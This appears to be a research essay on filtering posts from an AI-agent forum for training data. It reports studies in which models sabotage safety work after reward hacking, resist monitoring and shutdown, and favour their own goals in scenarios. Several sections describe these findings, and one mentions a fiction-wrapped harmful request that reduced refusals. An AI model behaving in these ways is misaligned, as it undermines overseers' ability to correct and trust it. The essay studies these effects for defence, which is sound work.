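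TruthfulQA, their test of factual accuracy, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than any false one. They also tested for emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow or seemingly unrelated data. Each model answered a short list of open questions ten times, and DeepSeek-3.2 graded the answers for alignment (roughly, how well-intentioned they were) on a scale up to 100. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

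| Training text | Strength | TruthfulQA | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.6 | 93.1 ± 3.7 |
| Moltbook | Low | 23.1 | 90.6 ± 3.9 |
| Moltbook | Medium | 21.2 | 80.0 ± 15.3 |
| Moltbook | High | 18.7 | 92.5 ± 6.6 |
| Reddit | Low | 20.9 | 92.5 ± 4.1 |
| Reddit | Medium | 21.3 | 75.0 ± 16.8 |
| Reddit | High | 21.4 | 86.9 ± 2.6 |

Training on Moltbook halved the TruthfulQA score, but training on Reddit lowered it almost as much. The Moltbook model got 22 fewer questions right than the Reddit model at high training strength and 18 more at low strength, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The Moltbook score falls steadily as training gets stronger while the Reddit score stays flat, which is a slight hint that agent-written text has an additional effect.

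The alignment scores are even less informative. For both kinds of text, they were lowest at medium strength, where the two intervals are so wide that they overlap almost completely. The paper's statement that Moltbook training lowers alignment to 70–80 fits only the medium-strength run. At high strength, the Moltbook model scored about the same as the original model. The high-strength runs used half the peak learning rate of the others, so they may not have changed the model more than the other runs did in every respect.

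Brach and colleagues conclude that Moltbook is about as risky as other unfiltered social media. Their results support this for average scores, though only for one model. They matched the two corpora by number of posts, not by length. They also had no control trained on neutral text, so it's unclear how much of the damage comes from social media and how much from training a chat model on any raw text.

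The researchers trained on every post, regardless of votes, and left out the comments. The result therefore shows the effect of who wrote the text, and a model trained only on the top-voted posts could turn out better or worse.

### The self-fulfilling hypothesis

A developer who tells a pretrained model that it is an AI assistant is in effect asking it to predict what an AI assistant would do. The model can base that prediction on all the text about AI in its training data, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive models. According to the self-fulfilling hypothesis, a model is more likely to behave badly if most of the text about AI in its training data describes AIs behaving badly.

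*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens, and only the text about AI differed. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice. The AIs behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

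The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers wrote thousands of synthetic documents for each of 2,671 scenarios, and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without them |
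|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. The extra stories of misbehaviour only moved the model from slightly below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to about 50%, and they made no difference in scenarios without matching documents. The good examples worked even in those scenarios, although Claude Opus 4.5 had written both sets of scenarios in the same format.

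Removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples. The researchers point out that many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the bad option and explains why it rejects it. A model trained without any text about such choices doesn't learn those reasons.

The benefit partly survived later training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, and the model trained on ordinary text chose it 34% of the time. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. Models trained on good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

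A developer could get such an effect with less than a billion tokens. When the researchers added only 500 million tokens of good examples at the very end of pretraining, the fine-tuned model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time without a special prompt, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on ten times as many throughout pretraining. Moltbook has enough text for this late stage, but its posts are much less focused than documents written for a specific scenario, and few of them describe an AI making a hard choice.

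### What later training leaves behind

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received reasoning training, mostly reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but no safety training.

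| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text per model | 5.5 billion tokens | 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | Reasoning, with nothing about safety |
| Two-option scenarios afterwards | Good examples far ahead | Good examples slightly ahead |
| More realistic chat tests | None of this kind | Good and bad examples about equal |
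| Tests of agents at work | None | No overall difference |

Both studies found that training on documents about good behaviour improves answers to the scenarios the documents were based on. The improvement lasts through later training, though the studies differ on how much of it remains. The gap between good and bad examples was largest in both studies on questions close to the training text. OpenAI's three models all scored well on the scenarios, which left less room for improvement.

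OpenAI also ran tests that Tice and colleagues did not, including conversations in which ChatGPT had tended to deceive users, a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, and coding tasks that the model can pass only by cheating. On most of the chat tests, models trained on good and bad examples performed similarly, and both did at least as well as a model that skipped this training stage. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment failures of any kind may make those failures easier to correct in later training, but has not tested this explanation.

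The two results are compatible, because a model may learn how an AI should answer questions about AI without acting that way when it has a job to do. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) produced this split on purpose in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their model's job was to assign crews to trading ships. They midtrained it on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who put a charter of fair rules before profit, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

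Replacing 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit cut this figure to 13%. The model retained its information about the charter and still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the documents, even without conflicting examples. In one model that didn't reason in writing, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when measured after ordinary fine-tuning, but by 8 points when measured after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's heavy use of reinforcement learning could therefore explain part of its weaker result.

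The charter documents had more influence where fine-tuning gave no examples. Two of the charter's seven rules never came up in fine-tuning, and midtraining raised compliance with them from 19% to 53% in the largest model. A disposition that a model absorbs from forum posts would probably follow the same pattern. Clear examples in later training would override it quickly, and it would matter most in situations the developer hadn't thought to cover.

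Training on text that explains why an AI holds certain values may generalise better than training on text that shows it picking the right option. Anthropic reports that training Claude on stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about its constitution, which sets out the values the model should have, improved its alignment on tests very different from the training text. Training Claude on dilemmas similar to those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits.

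### Agents writing about their own nature

Tice and colleagues' documents mostly describe AIs from the outside, whereas agents on Moltbook write about themselves in the first person. Threads about memory and consciousness are among the most active there. The closest experiment to training on such text is *Consciousness Cluster*, in which researchers trained GPT-4.1, a model that normally denies having feelings, to say that it is conscious. They took no position on whether the model could be conscious.

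The model acquired preferences that its training text had never mentioned. According to the summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the model disliked having its reasoning monitored, expressed sadness about being shut down, wanted lasting memory and autonomy, and claimed to deserve moral consideration. It remained cooperative on practical tasks. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted less.

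If votes favour posts in which agents claim an inner life, a model trained on the filtered posts may therefore learn to make such claims and also acquire related wishes that nobody selected for. But the evidence that votes favour these posts is weak, and a post can discuss consciousness without claiming it. GPT-4.1 was also trained to claim consciousness in its own answers to users, which probably affects a model's view of itself more than training on the same claim in someone else's posts.

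*When AI Says It Feels* measured how training on related text, about autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation, affected conversation. Sycophancy, accuracy under pressure from a user, and willingness to commit to an answer did not rise and fall together. The pattern also varied across base models, so a developer can't assume that text about selfhood will make all models more stubborn or all models more agreeable.

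Engagement may also distort what models learn about AI in general. According to one conjecture, alarming writing about AI spreads further than reassuring writing, so the web contains too much of it and models learn to predict that AIs will be treacherous. Preference training would then start from a character that already leans towards deception, and might refine that character without replacing it. The proposed remedy is to give reassuring text more weight in pretraining.

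This is a conjecture, not based on any measurement of which writing about AI spreads. Tice and colleagues' results fit part of it, since removing ordinary text about AI made their model choose better, but adding more stories of misbehaviour had little effect. If engagement does favour alarm, filtering by it may do more harm by discarding thoughtful accounts of good behaviour than by keeping stories of misbehaviour. Moltbook might not show the same bias as the human web. A warning about stolen credentials was very popular there around its launch, but warmer posts tend to get more likes on human platforms, and researchers have not compared votes for alarming and reassuring posts about AI.

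### Traits that readers can't see

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model, the student, on those numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Numbers from a misaligned teacher passed on misalignment in the same way.

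The usual explanation is that teacher and student start from the same parameters, so training the student to match any of the teacher's outputs moves its parameters in roughly the same direction as the teacher's moved. As a result, the student also picks up other traits of the teacher.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested training on prose, which is closer to forum posts than numbers are. The experiment told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase ordinary sentences, such as ones about microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. When the animal was the dolphin, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases preferred dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases.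 The effect was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for wolves and elephants, and not statistically clear for owls.

The content hardly mattered. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, the student's preference for them still rose by 18 points.

Abilities can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in words, then had it answer ordinary instructions. A student model trained on about 11,000 of those answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, while a control student didn't improve.

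Agents on Moltbook run on several models, so the effect matters much more if it passes between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using number sequences and small open models, most of which had 160 million parameters. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how large the increase was in those cases.

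| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore occurs, but it is weak. For the small Pythia models, much of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Random sequences with the same number frequencies produced 40–92% of the transfer in these models, but only 5–36% in the larger OLMo models. A writer's habits of word choice might carry a signal in the same way, but Tang and colleagues did not test prose.

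Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters, and that it depended heavily on the prompt. In one case, a student model named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13% of the time with no system prompt, against a baseline of 9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all parameters, but in a far smaller model. The effect evidently doesn't require LoRA in every model, but it may still be fragile in many practical settings.

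A model trained on Moltbook text would be most exposed to hidden traits in posts written by its close relatives. Most agents that state their model in their profile say they run on Claude, so Anthropic would have more reason for concern than a developer with an unrelated model. But the experiments used one teacher with one strong trait, while a forum mixes many agents with different instructions, whose quirks should partly cancel out. Weighting posts by votes reduces that variety, because a small number of agents receive a large share of the upvotes. It can also favour a hidden trait that no voter could detect, if the agents that have it happen to be popular.

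### Statements that the model disbelieves

Training on false statements can change a model's character as well as its knowledge. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while a very wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

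The model behaved worse on unrelated questions when the answers it was trained on were more wrong. In mathematics, training on mildly wrong answers left the rate of misaligned responses at 4%, while training on the most wrong ones raised it above 60%. General ability hardly changed. The model now answered open questions wrongly, but in multiple-choice tests it still assigned a higher probability to the true answers. The researchers think this conflict between what the model states and what it represents as true causes the misalignment.

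The researchers tested the idea on 12 facts about real events. For each fact, they prepared two sets of training answers that stated the same false outcome. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, a model described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. They removed the instructions before training the new model, leaving only the questions and answers.

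On 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent story caused less misalignment. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly the model still believed the truth. Among models trained to assert falsehoods, this estimate correlated with misalignment at 0.96, excluding one unusual fact about Pluto. This is good evidence that belief matters, though the experiment covered only 12 facts and the two sets of answers also differed in wording.

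A filter for harmful content would miss almost all the examples in the false datasets. A standard safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of the examples in datasets of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

By this mechanism, fabrication on a forum would matter most when it contradicts something the model has learned firmly. A model usually can't detect that an agent invented a story about fixing a bug overnight, so the story may do little damage beyond training the model to invent things. A richness score that lets plausible errors through would mostly admit this milder kind of fabrication. A first-person story about a human childhood is more worrying, because it contradicts what a model has learned about itself. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model to give false statements as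 its own answers. Raw forum posts might have a weaker effect, because a model can learn to treat them as other people's claims.

### Good advice in the wrong place

Fine-tuning on true and sensible text can still make a model's answers misaligned. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 answers that rightly encouraged people to keep or share things such as research data and open-source code. They then asked the models about situations where privacy mattered, such as those involving an app's user data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% before training to 11.9–31.2% afterwards.

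The models still did well on general alignment tests, and adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably fix the problem. The researchers had written the training answers and the test questions to resemble each other. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Moltbook's many posts about long-term memory are an example of such text. Telling other agents to save everything they learn may be good advice for project notes. But a model trained on thousands of such posts might give the same advice about a customer's medical history, even if every post was accurate, polite and deservedly popular.

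## Other ways to choose the text, and how to test a score before training

The simplest alternative to votes is a random sample of the text left after the developer removes spam and duplicates. Random sampling has no score gap, so each disposition keeps the share it has in the cleaned text. On Moltbook, that text is already agreeable. When Brach and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on the posts in their dataset, anger was the main emotion in 63 posts, about 0.03%, compared with 3.2% for approval.

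Cleaning the text is harder than sampling it. Brach and colleagues' rules for spam, slurs and extreme length removed less than 0.01% of text fields, although token minting was one of the most prominent topics in the data. A developer would also have to remove templated posts, for instance by keeping only one post from each group with the same first 200 characters.

A random sample of posts also favours whoever posts most, and the busiest agents published about 5,000 posts each in 12 days. Taking only a few posts from each author would limit this, but an owner with thousands of accounts could still flood the sample.

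Some evidence suggests that large models need little filtering. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text and on five filtered versions of it. With at least 330 million parameters and enough passes over the data, the models trained on the raw text predicted test text best. The researchers project that reaching this point with the full crawl would take about 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a similar trend at smaller scales. Keeping 3% of the text worked best at 10^20 operations, compared with 30% at 10^23.

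Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict text, while the rise from 3% to 30% is based on accuracy on benchmark tasks. A model can do well on both measures and still be sycophantic. Mohri and colleagues also expect harm from false text that looks just like good text. They found little of it in a crawl from before 2023, but an agent's invented story about fixing a bug is text of this kind.

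### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier gives each document a score for how much it resembles text that the developer trusts. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind would compute

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_crawl(x)),

where the two probabilities measure how typical document x is of the trusted set and of the ordinary crawl. A document can therefore score well simply by being unlike the crawl. In their experiments, stricter filtering usually made small models better at science questions, but often made them worse at predicting the trusted text itself. The researchers conclude that these classifiers help mainly by removing noise, and that their scores track style and subject more than any general quality.

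On a forum of agents, such a filter would remove minting posts and favour tidy explanations. It might also favour posts that sound like an AI assistant, because the trusted examples for the DCLM classifier included OpenHermes, a collection of mostly model-written answers, and agents' posts often sound like those answers. Nobody has tested this on Moltbook.

The filters take little compute to run, but a writer can easily raise a page's score by changing only its style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a language model to reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates educational value from 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three classifiers, about 5–7% of the pages that had failed the usual cutoff passed after rewording.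 Agents could write in this style from the start without extra effort.

Part of the problem comes from the language model that labelled the classifier's training data. Human raters scored 100 pages 0.77 points lower on average than a similar model did. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewording, so the typical difference is probably smaller. Even an accurate educational score would not measure every disposition. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, selecting tweets by quality preserved reasoning but not safety.

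### Checks against an outcome

Some posts make claims that a developer can test. In the earlier example of a scheduled job that runs twice, one post recommends a longer lock and the other says the agent's memory file is the cause. The developer can apply each fix, see whether the job still runs twice, and choose the post whose fix works, however plain its formatting.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a score based on correctness, such as passing unit tests or a proof checker, should not systematically favour agreement with a false belief. If it does, the check is faulty. But such a score doesn't filter out traits that don't affect the result. A correct fix with a flattering introduction passes as easily as one without, so the check doesn't change how common flattery is among correct posts.

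Developers already select model-written text this way. For its R1 model, released in January 2025, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples by generating many answers and keeping correct ones. Most forum text has no correct answer to check against. Even posts about agents' infrastructure often offer opinions or describe events that nobody can reproduce. Checking code from strangers also requires an isolated computer and someone to write the tests.

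The developer can't let the post's author supply the tests, because an agent can write tests that its own code is sure to pass. Weak tests could also let in examples that teach a model broader misbehavior as well as bad code. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, it also became more deceptive and sometimes sabotaged safety work.

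### Approval across groups that usually disagree

Community Notes is X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Contributors write notes and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. A plain average would let the larger political side decide, so the algorithm fits

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is rater u's general leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's position on an inferred political scale by the note's position on that scale, f_n, to account for raters liking notes from their own side. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the basic rule publishes a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

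Suppose that μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone and the two sides sit at 0.8 and −0.8. If one side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, the equation gives i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.625, so the note fails both conditions. A note that both sides rate 0.8 gets i_n = 0.6 and f_n = 0, and passes. (The real algorithm also pulls its estimates towards zero, which this example leaves out.)

The rule reduces the reward for partisan flattery, but people can manipulate it. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes, and work showing that accounts can fake agreement across party lines. The system also needs many ratings. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) describes a version that gives reliable raters more influence. On 45 million ratings, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the original's accuracy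 on widely rated notes, and it resisted simulated attacks better.

Language models now write many of the notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters all found model-written notes more helpful on average than human-written ones. But X doesn't let models rate notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that models write notes while only people rate them, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) confirms that people still decide which notes appear.

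On Moltbook, the raters would be models too. A developer could group voters by underlying model and keep posts that Claude, GPT and Gemini agents all like. But only the platform could do this, because the public data doesn't show who cast each vote. Even the platform would have little disagreement to learn from, because there are so few downvotes. The method also can't remove a bias that all the groups share. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, judges from all three model families preferred flattering answers, so flattery would count as consensus.

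### Screening for named dispositions

A developer worried about flattery can screen for it directly by having a model label each post and discarding those labelled as flattering. Suppose that 20% of posts flatter the reader, and that the model catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the others. Screening would cut the share of flattering posts to about 5% and discard 24% of all posts. This is a much larger reduction than any indirect filter is likely to achieve, although a labelling model costs more to run than a small classifier.

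Screening works only for traits the developer has named and the labeller can recognise. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They asked machine learning researchers to read 64 of these datasets and predict a behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and a leading language model in 86%, where guessing would have scored 50%.

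In 57% of trials, the model named the behaviour that the dataset was designed to cause, compared with 21% for the people. The model's score is somewhat inflated, because two thirds of the datasets caused the same behaviour and the model often defaulted to that answer. Ye and colleagues also selected datasets that were hard to read, so ordinary forum posts should be easier. But datasets can also cause unwanted behaviour by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and later found had made the model less honest.

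Researchers are working on better ways to predict, before training, what unintended behaviour a text will cause. *From Data to Behavior* (2026), for example, compares one such method with keyword searches and with a model's reading of the text. Removing every bad example may also have a drawback. Kenneth Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that pretraining on some toxic text gives a model a clearer representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later. Adding good examples may matter more than removing bad ones, since adding documents about well-behaved AI had the largest effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

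### Leaving agent platforms out

A developer of a large model could exclude Moltbook by its web address and lose almost nothing, because the site has so little text. Exclusion is also the only option here that blocks hidden traits of the kind found in subliminal learning, which no reader or labeller can see in the text.

The main weakness is that text doesn't stay on one site. Researchers have published copies of Moltbook in several datasets, and news articles quote its posts. Brach and colleagues warn that links could carry Moltbook's text into later crawls. The most common link target in their data was Moltbook itself, with 13,352 links, and blocking Moltbook would stop a crawler from following those. The next was GitHub, where agents can publish text that the block would miss. Agents also write on sites that people use, including Community Notes and the wiki they took over in June.

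Fine-tuning on Reddit posts lowered truthfulness about as much as fine-tuning on Moltbook posts did, so a developer who replaced Moltbook posts with Reddit posts would do little to protect truthfulness. Excluding Moltbook posts entirely would also discard useful material, such as accurate security warnings that exist nowhere else.

### Whose taste a filter follows

Every rule so far can be criticised for encoding somebody's taste. An educational filter favours science over literature, and a list of unwanted dispositions reflects the person who wrote it. Even a random sample reflects the tastes of the people who set up the most active agents. On this view, replacing votes with a classifier only means that a company makes the decision instead of a crowd.

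The objection is correct about warmth, humour and how much a model should discuss its own nature, since no experiment can settle the right amount of each. It is weaker for claims about the world, because whether a fix works, a link opens or a statistic appears in the cited source doesn't depend on who checks. A developer still has to decide that accuracy matters, but can then test whether the filter selects accurate text, and outsiders can repeat the test. For traits like warmth and humour, the developer can at least publish the labels and the reasons for them. Asking readers what they want doesn't avoid the problem, since the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study still preferred posts from their own side.

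### Corrections that keep the vote

Votes contain some useful information, so a developer may prefer to correct them. One correction is to sort posts into bands of similar length and topic, then keep the same fraction of each band, choosing the most upvoted posts. Posts then gain no advantage from being long or philosophical. This takes little work, although it also removes any credit that posts deserve for their length.

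Another option is to cap the weight of the top posts, for instance by counting every score above 50 as 50. This stops a few viral or manipulated posts from dominating the sample, but it does not necessarily reduce flattery. In the earlier example of strong selection, rare blunt hits that scored 10 cut the share of flattery from 20% to 0.3%. If the developer caps scores at 2, flattery rises to 39%, because the typical post now matters more than the hits. A cap mainly makes the result easier to predict from average scores.

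Mixing in reference data also limits the influence of votes, and the choice of reference text affects how much of it the developer needs. Wei and colleagues tested this with image generators. They wanted each of four categories to make up at least 8% of the output, even though raters initially preferred aeroplanes. They assigned each category a collection cost, from 1 for common images to 30 for rare ones.

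| Reference data | Share of training mix | Total cost per round | Smallest of the four categories after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| All categories equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen to protect the four categories | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

Meeting the target cost a third less with the chosen mix than with the 80% mix. This result comes from a single run with made-up costs, but the idea also applies to text. A developer who expects votes to favour agreement could fill the reference data with replies that politely correct a mistake.

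The most precise correction is the agreement penalty of Shapira and colleagues, which they designed for RLHF. For a prompt x that contains a false belief, it replaces the reward r of an answer y with

r_corr(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x)·A(x, y),

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the penalty is

λ(x) = max{0, (1/β)·log(m₁/m₀)}.

Here β is the optimisation pressure, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting answers. The penalty is just large enough to give both groups the same average weight, so training does not change the share of answers that agree. If correcting answers have the higher average weight, there is no penalty. With β = 1 and an average weight 1.65 times as high for agreeing answers, the penalty is log 1.65, or about 0.5.

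The penalty lowers the score of every agreeing answer to a prompt by the same amount, so the best of them stays the best. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that don't increase agreement, the model trained with this penalty is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. Since a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, they also give a version with a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs, which holds agreement steady only on average.

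The same idea works for a vote filter. If 18.2% of flattering posts pass the cutoff but only 8.0% of the others do, the developer can return flattery to its original share by discarding a random 56% of the flattering posts that passed.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. The penalty requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a writer agrees by leaving out inconvenient facts. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, and on a forum that often requires checking the post being answered.

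### Testing a score on a sample

A developer can find out much of what a score rewards before training. The developer first draws a random sample of posts and has labellers mark each one for every disposition of interest, such as flattery, without seeing the votes. The developer then compares the scores of flattering posts with those of other posts of similar length and topic, and uses the results to predict what the filter will keep.

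The invented figures below describe 2,000 posts, 400 (20%) of which flatter the reader. The filter keeps posts with at least five net upvotes. With a cutoff like this, the relevant score gap is the difference in pass rates between flattering posts and the rest.

| Band (invented data) | Flattering posts | Flattering posts that pass | Other posts | Other posts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, technical | 80 | 8 (10%) | 720 | 72 (10%) |
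| Long, technical | 60 | 15 (25%) | 340 | 68 (20%) |
| Short, reflective | 125 | 25 (20%) | 375 | 60 (16%) |
| Long, reflective | 135 | 81 (60%) | 165 | 66 (40%) |
| All posts | 400 | 129 (32%) | 1,600 | 266 (17%) |

The filter keeps 395 posts, 129 of them flattering, so the predicted share of flattery is 33%. With a sample of this size, the true figure is probably between 28% and 37%.

About half of the rise comes from length and topic. If flattering posts had passed at the same rate as the others in their band, 94 of them would have survived, and their share would have been 26%. The rest of the rise comes from gaps in pass rates within bands, and only the gap for long, reflective posts is unlikely to be due to chance. Keeping an equal fraction of every band would lower the predicted share of flattering posts to 23%. The developer could then apply a penalty only to long, reflective posts.

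Rare traits need more labels. To have a good chance of noticing that a filter doubles a trait from 1% to 2%, the developer would need to label roughly 2,300 posts each from the whole corpus and the kept text. Labels can also be biased. If voters like enthusiasm, a model that labels enthusiasm as flattery will overstate how much the filter favours flattery, so people should check some of its labels. To identify fabrication, the labeller needs to look up the claim, because a well-made invention reads like a true report.

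Next, someone should read a few hundred of the kept posts, and some that narrowly missed the cutoff, without a list of traits in mind. This may reveal a problem that nobody thought to label, such as one author's catchphrase appearing in a tenth of the text.

The experiment by Ye and colleagues shows that reading the text won't reveal every side effect, so a small trial run is worthwhile too. The developer can fine-tune one small model on the kept posts and another on the same amount of randomly chosen text, then compare them. In the experiment, 72% of the datasets that changed a 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same effect on all five other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. For the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, the figure was 53%. Some effects also disappeared when the researchers trained the same model again, so one trial may not be enough.

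### Predicting behaviour from preference data

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has automated part of this test. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) run each pair of answers through a model and use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They then measure which features are more active in the answers raters chose than in those they rejected.

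To find preferences specific to one kind of text, they group similar pairs and calculate

Δ = (average difference inside the group) − (average difference outside it).

Chosen answers may be longer throughout the dataset, which would make many features look popular. The subtraction removes that general advantage, much as length bands do for votes.

The researchers tested the method on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one open preference dataset, Dolci. They predicted which groups of features would become more active, trained the model on the dataset's pairs, and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what changed. For effects tied to particular kinds of prompt, they explained 58%, partly because such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

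Besides the invented links and the praise for nonsensical physics, the method found pairs that made the model refuse fewer harmful requests after training. In these pairs, a user put a harmful request inside a fictional story, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. Another group of pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die, which developers would be unlikely to test for. To check the method, the researchers planted talk of goblins in 5% of the training data. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and the method traced this to the planted data.

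Bhalla and colleagues found problems more easily than they fixed them. They tried removing the responsible text, subtracting a penalty from the reward, and adjusting the model's internal activity during training. They also tried adding a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. The penalty, which has the same form as the one for agreement, worked best for restoring refusals of harmful requests. But of four narrower problems, only the invented links became clearly less common. General sycophancy never fell below its level before preference training, even under a penalty heavy enough to damage the model's other abilities.

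A developer could apply the method to Moltbook by pairing posts from the same topic and week and treating the one with more upvotes as the chosen answer. This would show which concepts attract more upvotes, including ones that nobody thought to label.
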